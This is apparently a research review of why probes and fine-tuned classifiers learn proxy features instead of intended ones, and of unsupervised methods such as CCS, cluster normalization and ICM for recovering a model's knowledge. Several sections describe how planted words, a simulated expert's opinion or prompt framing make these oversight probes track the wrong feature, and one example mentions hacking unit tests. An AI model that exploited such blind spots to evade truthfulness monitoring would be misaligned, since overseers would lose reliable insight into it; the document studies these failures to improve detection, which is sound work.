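The algebra used earlier for mass mean shift also explains most of the probe ranking. Let the vector a be the average difference in activations between the two values of feature A. The researchers measure it with feature B balanced, so that B's effect cancels. Let b be the corresponding difference for feature B, and suppose that the two effects add up. The difference between the averages of the two training classes is then a + b, which gives the probe its direction. Measured from the midpoint, a conflict case with the first value of A and the second value of B has an average activation of (a − b)/2, so its score is

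(a + b)·(a − b)/2 = (|a|² − |b|²)/2

The probe therefore follows the feature with the longer vector. This holds even when the two vectors are not at right angles, because the terms containing a·b cancel.

Suppose a and b are perpendicular, with lengths 3 and 1, so that a = (3, 0) and b = (0, 1). The probe's direction is (3, 1). An average training passage lies at (1.5, 0.5) and scores 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. A conflict case lies at (1.5, −0.5) and scores 4.5 − 0.5 = 4. The probe is therefore almost as confident on the conflict case as on its training data, although feature B points the other way. Because the lengths are squared, a feature that moves the activations three times as far contributes nine times as much to the score.

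The formula also explains why a single rating per feature works. The score is the difference between A's strength, |a|²/2, and B's strength, |b|²/2.

The derivation depends on several assumptions:

- The effects of the two features add up. In real activations they do so only approximately.
- The probe's direction is the difference of the class averages. This is exactly true of a classifier that assigns each passage to the nearest average. It is roughly true of the heavily regularized logistic probe in the study.
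- The activations vary equally in all directions around their averages. If they don't, the lengths of a and b have to be measured relative to that variation, so a small but consistent difference can beat a larger, noisier one.

In the experiments, the activation difference predicted probe strength well, even for odd features such as a random string, capital letters and leetspeak, though the relationship was slightly curved.

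### Where fine-tuning differs

Across the 37 features, the strength rankings for fine-tuning and for the passage-averaged probe have a Spearman correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The correlation was 0.87 in an earlier round with 21 features. It fell because the researchers added inserted marks and safety-related features, on which the two methods disagree most.

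Inserted trigger strings are much stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the average activations would suggest. A likely reason is that averaging over a passage dilutes a single planted word, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn to attend to that word when it answers. The researchers offer this only as an intuition, but another of their measurements fits it. Activation differences at the answer token correlated at 0.85 with fine-tuning strength, compared with 0.63 for differences averaged over the passage. In three other models, the answer-token probe also matched Qwen3-1.7B's fine-tuning ranking more closely (0.86 to 0.89) than the passage-averaged probe did (0.65 to 0.71).

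So some of the gap between probing and fine-tuning comes from reading the activations in different places. The layer also matters. Language is a strong feature in the early layers and especially in the last ones, but is much weaker in the middle. Whether a passage argues for a position shows the opposite pattern. A developer could therefore weaken a known proxy by choosing a layer where it has little effect. This would not help much with lying or sycophancy, which are among the weakest features at every layer.

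Fine-tuning is also less regular than probing. When the researchers trained on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones, the fine-tuned model learned mood. When they paired confidence with sadness instead, it learned confidence. A single strength per feature cannot explain this, because changing the pairing should not change which feature the model learns. The derivation predicts no such reversal for a probe, because the direction becomes a − b and the conflict case becomes (a + b)/2, which gives the same score as before. Probes did almost never reverse. Reversals were more common for features with correlated activations, but the researchers could not find the cause.

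Results were also unstable when two features had similar strengths. About 40 percent of these fine-tuning runs ended in a model that gave the same letter for nearly every passage and so used neither feature. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model followed.

The probe ranking carried over almost perfectly (0.98 to 0.99) to four other models, including one with 32 billion weights. The fine-tuning ranking carried over less well (0.82 to 0.92). In tests with the earlier set of 21 features, reward models and models trained with direct preference optimization followed the same feature as ordinary fine-tuned models when the two features were far apart in strength. The researchers also trained models to act differently on the two classes, for example cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other. The feature that fine-tuned models had followed in the labeling task also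 determined which behavior these models showed. Probes and fine-tuning agreed less when there were six features instead of two.

### What changes the winner

The developer in the code example knows which rule she wants, so she could simply put it in the prompt. The researchers tested this with instructions that named one feature, described its two values, and told the model to ignore every other property of the text. They compared the result with a neutral prompt of the same shape. (Inoculation prompting also names a feature during training, but does so to keep the model from adopting an unwanted behavior.)

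Naming a feature in the instruction shifted the fine-tuned model toward that feature in the large majority of the 1,326 combinations of feature pair and named feature. It usually did so even when the named feature had been losing, which is the case that matters in practice. However, the shift does not always make the intended feature win, and the model followed some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, less when the instruction named them.

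Naming a feature in the instruction changed the model's answer but barely changed the probe's results. The instruction came before the passage, so the passage's activations could have reflected it, but they hardly changed. This may help explain why LAT, the GENIES method that names a concept in the prompt, did no better when the prompt included the criterion, although LAT reads its activations at different words.

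Making the losing feature more blatant had a similarly uneven effect. For lying, this meant making every sentence a dramatic falsehood, as in the passage about tides. The change moved the fine-tuned classifiers toward the losing feature by about 3.7 nats on average, which flipped 58 percent of near-ties but none of the clear wins, whose margins were 10 to 30 nats. The probes moved by only 0.22 nats on average, and one of 663 contests changed winner.

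*Counterexamples* are conflict cases added to the training data with labels that follow the weaker, intended feature. For both methods, the effect of counterexamples depended on their number rather than their share of the data. This does not fit the simple derivation, in which a probe uses only class averages and 6 counterexamples among 600 passages would have the same effect as 60 among 6,000. Logistic training may explain the difference, because it gives more weight to examples that the classifier gets badly wrong. For the same reason, the earlier suggestion that six conflict cases would hardly affect a representation method holds for a plain difference of means, but not necessarily for a logistic probe.

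The researchers then added an entire third cell. In the code example, the developer would train on Spanish code, English prose and English code, with both kinds of code labeled X, and test on Spanish prose. Across the 663 pairs, this usually moved the classifier 10 to 20 nats toward the intended feature. The classifier gave the right result on the fourth cell in 69 percent of cases but failed systematically when the proxy was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended feature. Most failures involved safety-related behaviors such as lying. When the proxy was a transformation of the whole text, such as leetspeak, the third cell barely helped.

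The failures are less surprising given that three cells do not determine the rule. "X means code" and "X means code or Spanish" both fit all three, but they give different labels to Spanish prose. A classifier can fit the third cell by adding the intended feature while still using the proxy.

Larger models helped fine-tuning in particular. Under fine-tuning, all the safety-related features were stronger in Qwen3.6-27B than in the small model. Harmful advice gained a lot, while the others gained less and mostly remained weak. At this size, naming the feature worked well for all of them, even lying. The effects on probes were again smaller.

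On this evidence, the researchers suggest that fine-tuning may be easier to steer toward the intended feature than a probe when the confound cannot be fully removed. This is narrower than claiming that fine-tuning generalizes better. Without an instruction or counterexamples, both methods usually learn the stronger feature, which may not be the intended one for either method.

### How reliable the study is

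The study has not been peer reviewed, and AI systems ran most of the experiments. People designed the experiments and wrote the report, but they did not review the code in detail. They read the AI systems' write-ups, ran an automated reviewer, and spot-checked that the code reproduced the main numbers. The lead researcher thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80 percent chance of being right. The biggest worry is the data, because language models wrote and checked the passages and the researcher looked at only some of them.

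The probe result is better supported, because a derivation predicts it and five models gave nearly the same ranking. The steering results come mainly from one small model, and there is no equally good explanation of what fine-tuning does. The passages are also cleaner than real data, where a proxy rarely matches the intended criterion perfectly and several proxies may compete.

### Extractability, an earlier explanation

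According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann and Lampinen found in 2020 that image models trained on two equally predictive features tend to favor one, usually the one that a linear classifier could more easily decode from the untrained network. The models sometimes preferred a feature that was linearly related to the labels over a more predictive one that was nonlinearly related.

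*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from an apparent contradiction in the behavior of BERT, a language model released in 2018. Probes of BERT could recover who does what to whom in a sentence with more than 90 percent accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning on a dataset about logical implication, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. In the training data, 90 percent of examples with such overlap were labeled as implication.

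They proposed that two things determine which feature a fine-tuned model uses. One is the amount of evidence against the proxy, measured as the share of training examples in which the proxy occurs without the intended feature. The other is each feature's *extractability*, or how easily a classifier can learn to detect it. They measured this by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who has the model's representations. A classifier that quickly becomes accurate gives a low MDL. The relative extractability of the intended feature t against the spurious feature s is then

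MDL(s)/MDL(t)

A higher value means that t is easier to learn relative to s, so the model should need less evidence to adopt it.

Their first test used sequences of ten numbers and a small neural network without pretraining. The proxy was always the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network learned the right rule without error when only 0.1 percent of the data were counterexamples. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers are equal, its MDL was roughly a thousand times the proxy's, and the network failed to learn the rule even when a large share of the data contradicted the proxy.

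Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and other pretrained models to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 20 artificial datasets. In one dataset, the intended feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the proxy was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. They found statistically significant correlations between relative extractability and the features the models used. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its outputs instead of showing it the right ones.

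Extractability resembles feature strength, but the two can differ. In the number experiments, Lovering and colleagues computed MDL by training all of a network's weights to detect one feature at a time. Their measure therefore reflects how easily training can build a detector, as well as how visible the feature already is in fixed activations. This could explain why extractability predicts fine-tuning well and passage-averaged activation differences predict it less well. A planted word may be very easy to learn but hardly affect the average.

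Their counterexamples also fit a second rule, much as the third cell does. The data contain examples with both features, with neither, and with the proxy alone, so the labels fit both "the intended feature is present" and "both features are present". In the number experiments, all the networks eventually recognized the intended feature when the proxy accompanied it, but some did not recognize it when it appeared alone.

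Lovering and colleagues point out that they did not show that extractability causes a fine-tuned model to use a feature. They suggest training a model on an intermediate task that makes the intended feature easier to extract, and checking whether the fine-tuned model then uses it more. Feature strength predicts the winner accurately, but it was not shown to be a cause either, because the researchers did not directly change a feature's activation difference to see whether the winner changed.

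### Feature distortion

Fine-tuning can also generalize badly because it changes the pretrained features, which is a separate problem from learning a proxy. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, first for a simple linear network and then for image models.

Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has produced the feature x₁ + x₂. The final layer only has to multiply this feature by 2. But x₂ is zero in every training example.

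- A linear probe keeps the feature fixed and learns the multiplier 2, so it is right on all inputs.
- Fine-tuning, starting from a multiplier of 0, adjusts the multiplier and the feature together. With very small steps, it ends with a multiplier of about 1.25 and the feature 1.6x₁ + x₂. The output is 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is perfect on the training data and wrong whenever x₂ is not zero.

Fine-tuning changes the feature's weight on x₁ but leaves its weight on x₂ unchanged, because no training example depends on x₂. The two weights then no longer match, which Kumar and colleagues call *feature distortion*. They prove that a linear probe has far lower error on the test data than fine-tuning when the pretrained features are nearly perfect and the test data include directions absent from training. Stopping fine-tuning early does not remove the problem.

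They propose training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole model from there. The final layer is already close to correct when fine-tuning starts, so the features need to change much less. They compared the three methods on ten shifts between image datasets, such as from sketches to photographs and other kinds of pictures.

| Method | Accuracy on data like the training set | Accuracy on shifted data |
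|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The linear probe was more accurate than fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were shifts whose test data closely replicate the training data. Kumar and colleagues report that fine-tuning can also do better when the pretrained features are worse. The largest gap was on the shift from sketches, where the probe was 79.7 percent accurate and fine-tuning 55.5 percent. Using the shifted data to choose the stopping point and learning rate raised fine-tuning's average only to 61.3 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for the probe. Distortion is also a plausible reason why LoRA did so badly at detecting AI-generated images, although the theorem concerns full fine-tuning.

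These results seem to favor probes, while the feature-strength study favors fine-tuning, but the two concern different problems. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the training data determine the correct multiplier for the pretrained feature. Confounded labels leave open the choice between code and language, a case the theorem's conditions exclude. Freezing the features can prevent damage to the right one, but it doesn't help a probe identify it.

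### Shortcut saturation in small transformers

A strong proxy can sometimes help a model learn the intended rule, as long as the training data contain some conflict cases. Chou and Hoang (*When Data Imbalance Helps*, 2026) trained very small transformers from scratch on sequences of five whole numbers between 0 and 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the proxy was whether the largest number was odd or even, which is easier to compute. They varied the share r of training examples in which the two rules agree, and tested the models only on conflict cases. A run counted as a success if the model got all 2,048 conflict cases right at any checkpoint.

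| Share r where the rules agree | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% of runs succeeded | 0% |
| 0.7 | 7% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 77% |

A stronger proxy trapped the one-layer models, as expected, but had the opposite effect on the two-layer models. Chou and Hoang explain this by *shortcut saturation*. At r = 0.9, a model soon learns the proxy and gets nearly all the agreeing examples right. The loss on those examples falls almost to zero, so they contribute little to the updates, and the conflict cases, which the model still gets wrong, dominate. In the two-layer models with two heads, the gradients from the conflict cases were about 17 times as large as those from the agreeing examples by the end of training. A model with enough capacity can then switch to the intended rule.

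The evidence for this mechanism is correlational. One-layer models at r = 0.9 also had a ratio of about 9 but did not learn the rule, so large gradients from conflict cases are not enough to teach it. Success was also often temporary under stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Of 30 two-layer runs, 21 reached a perfect score at some point, but 15 of those later fell back to nearly following the proxy.

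At r = 0.5, the largest number carries no information about the label, so the zero there means the model failed to learn a difficult rule, not that a useful proxy misled it. Imbalance may therefore help partly by giving the model an easier place to start.

This experiment always used 16,384 examples, so raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the conflict cases from about 8,200 to 1,600. Fewer conflict cases led to more successes, whereas in the feature-strength study more counterexamples helped. The models are hardly comparable, since one set started from random weights and the other from a pretrained language model. But the result is evidence against discarding proxy-consistent examples merely to balance a dataset. When every label fits the proxy, as in the developer's original data, saturation doesn't help, because there are no misclassified conflict cases to keep training going.

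## Can contrast pairs find the intended rule without labels?

Contrast pairs can recover the intended rule without labels if that rule is the most prominent feature on which the two answers to a question differ. If a proxy is more prominent, methods that use contrast pairs tend to find the proxy instead. The reason to try working without labels is that confounded labels misled both probes and fine-tuned models in the experiments described so far. Instead of labels, CCS uses the fact that the right answer to a clear yes-no question cannot be both "Yes" and "No".

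### How CCS works

Suppose the developer from the code example has a pile of unlabeled passages. The procedure that Burns and colleagues designed would go as follows:

1. Write each question out twice, once with each answer. One text is the passage followed by "Is this passage code? Yes", and the other ends in "No". Exactly one of the two is true. Any two mutually exclusive answers will do, such as "positive" and "negative" for a movie review.
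2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token, φ(x⁺) for "Yes" and φ(x⁻) for "No".
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text.
4. Train a linear probe p on the results so that it gives the two members of each pair confident, opposite scores.
5. For a new question, average the two estimates that the answer is "Yes": ½(p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)).
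6. Decide which end of the scale means "true".

Step 3 removes an obvious wrong solution. The two members of every pair differ in their last word as well as in their truth, so a probe that only detected the word "Yes" would give them perfectly opposite scores. After the subtraction, both groups have an average of zero and no longer form two separate clusters.

The loss for one pair in step 4 is

L = (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

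The first term measures consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second measures confidence and is small when at least one of these probabilities is close to 0.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
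| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A probe could reach zero loss on the consistency term alone by outputting 0.5 for every input, or on the confidence term alone by outputting 0 for every input. For the pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.2, step 5 gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the prediction is "Yes".

Step 6 is necessary because scores of 0 and 1 have the same loss as scores of 1 and 0, so the probe sorts the questions into two groups without indicating which group is which. Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and reported the higher accuracy, so they took one piece of information from the labels. They also describe a way to tell the groups apart without labels. If two statements land in opposite groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The group that this new statement falls into must be the false one.

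### Principal components instead of a loss

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), on the same pairs. It finds the direction along which the differences between each question's two normalized activations vary most. The side of zero on which a question falls along this direction determines its answer. If truth is the main difference within a pair, the difference should point one way when "Yes" is correct and the other way when "No" is. This method doesn't use the rule that probabilities add up to 1, so comparing it with CCS shows how much that rule contributes.

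### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including movie reviews, topic classification, reading comprehension and common-sense questions, with about nine prompt wordings per dataset. For the main comparison, they asked each model directly and adjusted its threshold so that it chose each answer half the time ("calibrated" zero-shot). The averages exclude T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

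| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 70.1% | 4.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Probe trained on true labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

CCS's four-point lead over prompting shrinks to just under two points without T5, the model on which CCS scored 71.5 percent and prompting 58.8. On RoBERTa, CCS did two points worse than prompting. All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether CCS would beat prompting on a current model. PCA came within about a point of CCS, which suggests that CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs.

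Other results were better evidence that CCS had found something like truth. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 percent accuracy on other datasets, which it could hardly have done by learning a quirk of the reviews. In another test, Burns and colleagues placed the answer in the middle of the text, so that the final-token outputs of the model DeBERTa should not be informative. CCS was still 93.7 percent accurate, compared with 71.6 percent for predictions from those outputs.

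They also tried to make models answer wrongly by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. On UnifiedQA, the accuracy of calibrated zero-shot prompting fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This is what we would expect if the activations still contained the right answer. But the other models were mostly unaffected, and a prefix with correct answers had similar effects, so the absurd prefix may simply have confused UnifiedQA.

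### Why the method might avoid a proxy

Confounded labels reward a probe for following the proxy. CCS uses no labels, so it isn't rewarded in this way, and the developer can also include passages she cannot label. For example, she could add English code and Spanish prose without knowing which is which.

Contrast pairs cancel whatever their two members share, as in the GENIES method CRA. A probe that detected Spanish would score both members high, perhaps 0.9 each, for a loss of 1.45. In the PCA version, the subtraction removes the language directly.

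### How a shared feature can return

The cancellation is incomplete if the model reacts to "Yes" and "No" differently in Spanish passages than in English ones. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how this lets a shared feature mislead the probe. In a simplified version of their argument, the difference between the activations of a pair is

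φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻) = v ± w ± t

Here v is the average difference between "Yes" and "No". w is added for Spanish passages and subtracted for English ones, and t is added when "Yes" is true and subtracted when "No" is true. If the data contain all four combinations of language and correct answer equally often, subtracting the group averages removes v and leaves ±w ± t.

A probe along t detects whether the passage is code, and a probe along w detects whether it is Spanish. Both give opposite scores to the two members of every pair, so both have a low loss. If w and t are perpendicular, PCA returns the direction of the longer one. Vector length also determined which feature the probes trained on labels learned, but here the vectors describe how each feature changes the effect of the answer.

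Without the conflict cases, dropping the labels would not help the developer. In her original collection, code is always Spanish, so w and t always have the same sign and the method can find only their sum, w + t. As with labeled probes, the longer vector determines the answer on English code. Dropping the labels therefore helps mainly by letting her use conflict cases that she could not have labeled.

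The subtraction can also weaken the truth signal. Suppose "Yes" is correct for 90 percent of the questions. The average difference is then v + 0.8t (ignoring w), and subtracting it reduces the variance along t to 36 percent of what it would be in a balanced dataset. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports a failure in unbalanced datasets that this loss of variance may partly explain. All the training sets in the original study had equal numbers of each answer, and arranging that requires some knowledge of the labels.

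### A theorem about the loss

Burns and colleagues expected CCS to work because few features other than truth should be consistent across negations. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly.

Let h(q) be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. It could be whether the passage is Spanish, or the result of a coin toss. Define a probe by

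p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The theorem states that this probe has the lowest possible loss and that its averaged prediction is h(q). The proof only requires substituting these scores into the formulas:

- The consistency term is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0.
- The confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because one of h and 1 − h is always 0.
- The averaged prediction is ½(h + 1 − (1 − h)) = h.

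Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers outputs in between. It applies to any trained probe and any other way of answering the questions. Subtracting both of the probe's scores from 1 wherever the two disagree produces a new probe that gives the other answers and has the same loss. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8.

This theorem uses a corrected confidence term, which takes the minimum over p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The original term omits the last two, so it counts only scores near 0 as confident and favors low scores for no good reason. With the correction, both pairs of scores in the example have a loss of 0.02.

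The theorems assume that the probe can be any function. They do not show that a linear probe could represent a given h, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues point out both limits and run experiments to see what training finds.

### Planted words and Alice's opinion

In one experiment, researchers asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, whether movie reviews were positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised methods identified the sentiment well on the unmodified prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50 percent with the extra words. PCA and k-means, a standard clustering method, separated the prompts by the extra word. The results for CCS varied with the probe's random starting values, and many of the 50 runs predicted the extra word with 100 percent accuracy.

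A probe trained on the true labels continued to work, so the activations still contained the sentiment. The failure was one of selection.

Another experiment used an opinion as the distractor, which is more likely to appear in real data than the words "banana" and "shed". The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. With Chinchilla and T5, this happened after a single mention of her view. A version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions needed about five mentions.

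Alice corresponds to the human simulator in the story of the diamond and the vault, because her opinions are a coherent set of answers that may be wrong. But Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probe may not represent her beliefs. It could be detecting whether the word in her opinion matches the word in the answer, which would produce the same scores.

A subtler version did not state Alice's opinion. In worked examples, she classified texts correctly except those about companies, which she mislabeled because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs gave the answer Alice would have given. These runs were accurate on other topics, so they had not failed to learn the task. PCA and k-means mostly kept giving the correct answer.

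The wording of the prompt mattered even when nobody planted a feature. On TruthfulQA, Chinchilla's activations gave better results when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths. Without labels, the developer would have no principled way to choose between such prompts.

### What a loss permits and what training finds

One reply to the theorem is that its argument would apply to ordinary training with confounded labels, which permits many rules but still sometimes produces a classifier that learns the intended one. A linear probe can generalize only along directions in the model's activations, and a rule that picks each answer by coin toss has no such direction. CCS could therefore work reliably if truth were usually the most prominent feature that flips with the answer.

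This reply is right about the theorem, but accepting it means giving up the original argument for CCS. If success depends on truth being prominent in the data, the consistency of truth explains very little of it, and a developer would need some other reason to believe that truth is prominent in her data. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed on individual questions more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, although PCA does not use the consistency condition.

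Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Farquhar and colleagues departed from this procedure in one respect, by reporting every run. Keeping only the lowest-loss run might have removed some bad probes, but only if truth happened to fit the loss better than the planted feature did, and nothing in the loss makes that more likely.

Farquhar and colleagues report another defense from Burns, that a model may contain only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. They expect future methods to have the same problem, since any consistency rule that holds for knowledge should also hold for the beliefs of a coherent character. Neither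 side has counted the truth-like features in a model.

### Cluster normalization

Laurito and colleagues found a way to remove some distracting features without knowing what they are. Their method changes only the normalization:

1. Average the two activations in each pair. The effect of truth should mostly cancel, while "Banana" or "Shed" remains.
2. Group these averages with a clustering algorithm that does not need the number of clusters in advance.
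3. Subtract the "Yes" and "No" averages within each cluster instead of across the whole dataset, and rescale each cluster to unit variance.
4. Train CCS or run PCA as before.

In the earlier notation, the pairs with "Banana" differ by v + w ± t and those with "Shed" by v − w ± t. Subtracting v + w from the first cluster and v − w from the second leaves only ±t.

They used Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, to repeat the experiments with planted words and with Alice's opinion. The table shows how accurately the probes classified the sentiment of the reviews. The test data was normalized in the ordinary way, so the probes could not rely on the clusters during testing.

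| Method | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with cluster normalization | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PCA | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| PCA with cluster normalization | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Probe trained on true labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Cluster normalization recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four comparisons. The results also suggest that the original problem is less severe than Farquhar and colleagues found. Most CCS probes on Mistral-7B did poorly on sentiment once Alice had given her opinion, but only a few tracked her opinion. In other models, the opinion often distracted the probes, though less strongly than in the 2023 experiments. In a follow-up to the experiment on Alice's unstated views, Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the failure on any of three models.

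Cluster normalization has little effect when the prompt changes the kind of knowledge the model draws on. On a set of claims designed to exploit misconceptions, CCS was 66 percent accurate with a plain prompt and 76 percent accurate when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. With cluster normalization, the figures were 65 and 76 percent. Laurito and colleagues conclude that their method does not separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

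Cluster normalization would also fail on the developer's original collection. If the algorithm grouped the passages by language, every passage in the Spanish cluster would be code, and subtracting the cluster's average would remove t along with w. Each cluster has to include questions with both answers, so she would again need conflict cases, though not labels for them. Canavan and colleagues tried the method on some of their test datasets and did not think the results changed their conclusions about how hard these problems are to overcome.

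### Newer tests of CCS

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, retested CCS on Llama-2-7b with nine datasets and 30 random starts for each. With activations taken at the answer itself, CCS was at least 99 percent accurate on simple facts about cities and on Spanish-English translations, but only 54 percent on RTE, a dataset about logical implication. On another implication dataset, SNLI, accuracy ranged from 49 to 90 percent depending on the random start.

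They then removed one term of the loss at a time. On Amazon reviews, CCS was 93 percent accurate with both terms, 94 percent with only the confidence term, and 67 percent with only the consistency term. On movie reviews, the figures were 87, 81 and 60 percent. The consistency term, which expresses the logic of negation, was therefore less important than the confidence term.

A direction can be consistent simply because the activations hardly vary along it. Every text then scores about 0.5, so the two scores in each pair add up to about 1. The confidence term pushes the probe toward directions with large variation, and probes trained on that term alone came close to the first principal component. This explains why CCS behaves so much like PCA and why a prominent distractor can mislead both methods.

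Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to how much the activations vary. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the positions of a pair's two members along a direction of length 1. One version of their method finds the direction that makes the sum

Σ s⁺s⁻

as negative as possible, which happens when the two members lie far from zero on opposite sides. Linear algebra gives the answer directly as an eigenvector of a matrix, so no random start is involved. The accuracy matched CCS almost exactly where CCS was stable, and fell between its best and worst runs where it was not.

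The calculation also ranks other directions by eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the two answers differ along each direction. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single feature. If several are large, the top direction may not represent truth.

This happened on COPA, a dataset of questions about which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of another. CCS did little better than guessing. Schouten and Bloem examined the examples with the most extreme scores and found that the top direction tracked sentiment. In a question about a host who had served dinner, for example, it separated "his guests went hungry" from "his guests were gracious". The second direction predicted the right answer with 70 percent accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run. Because no one had planted sentiment in this dataset, it gives more realistic evidence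 than the banana and shed experiments that a proxy can rank above the truth.

It also gives some support to listing the truth-like features and choosing among them. The list was short enough to inspect on COPA, but Schouten and Bloem needed the dataset's labels to establish that the second direction was the useful one. A developer could make that choice with a few labeled conflict cases, because choosing among a handful of candidate directions takes far less information than training a classifier.

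*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds on the original CCS loss and adds measures of how robust the extracted knowledge is. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even CCS needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases, which someone has to construct. Wen and colleagues compared CCS with ICM and found that CCS is also sensitive to the choice of layer. Even with the best layer for each dataset, CCS scored well below ICM on all three of their benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, CCS reached 63 percent and ICM reached 91 percent.

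## Can a search for coherent labels find the intended rule?

A search for coherent labels can work about as well as training on correct labels when the task names a criterion that the base model has already learned. Nobody seems to have tested whether it still works when a planted proxy competes with that criterion. The search method is internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues describe in a paper revised in January 2026. ICM looks for a set of labels, whereas CCS looks for a direction in a model's activations.

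### How ICM scores a set of labels

ICM turns every task into claims that a base model marks True or False. For a math problem, the prompt contains the problem, a proposed solution, and the words "I think this Claim is". The model then supplies the next word.

Suppose D is a set of examples xᵢ with provisional labels yᵢ. The first part of the score is *mutual predictability*:

P(D) = Σ log P_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples)

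P_θ is the probability the base model assigns. To compute one term of the sum, ICM puts all the other examples and their labels into the prompt and reads the probability of yᵢ. The sum is close to zero when the model can easily predict every label from the others, and strongly negative when the labels follow no pattern that the model picks up.

The second part counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σ Σ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

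Here c is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 if they don't. Wen and colleagues describe c the other way round, but the score only works with this definition. The constraints are simple. Two different answers to the same math problem cannot both be correct, and if response A is better than B, B is not better than A.

The full score is

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

The constant α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to 30 or 20.

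### An example with four statements

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements about harmlessness:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do 3 and 4. Wen and colleagues give no probabilities for this example, so the probabilities in the table are made up to show the arithmetic.

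| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the rest | P | I | U if α = 1 | U if α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.97 | −0.12 | 4 | −4.12 | −10.1 |

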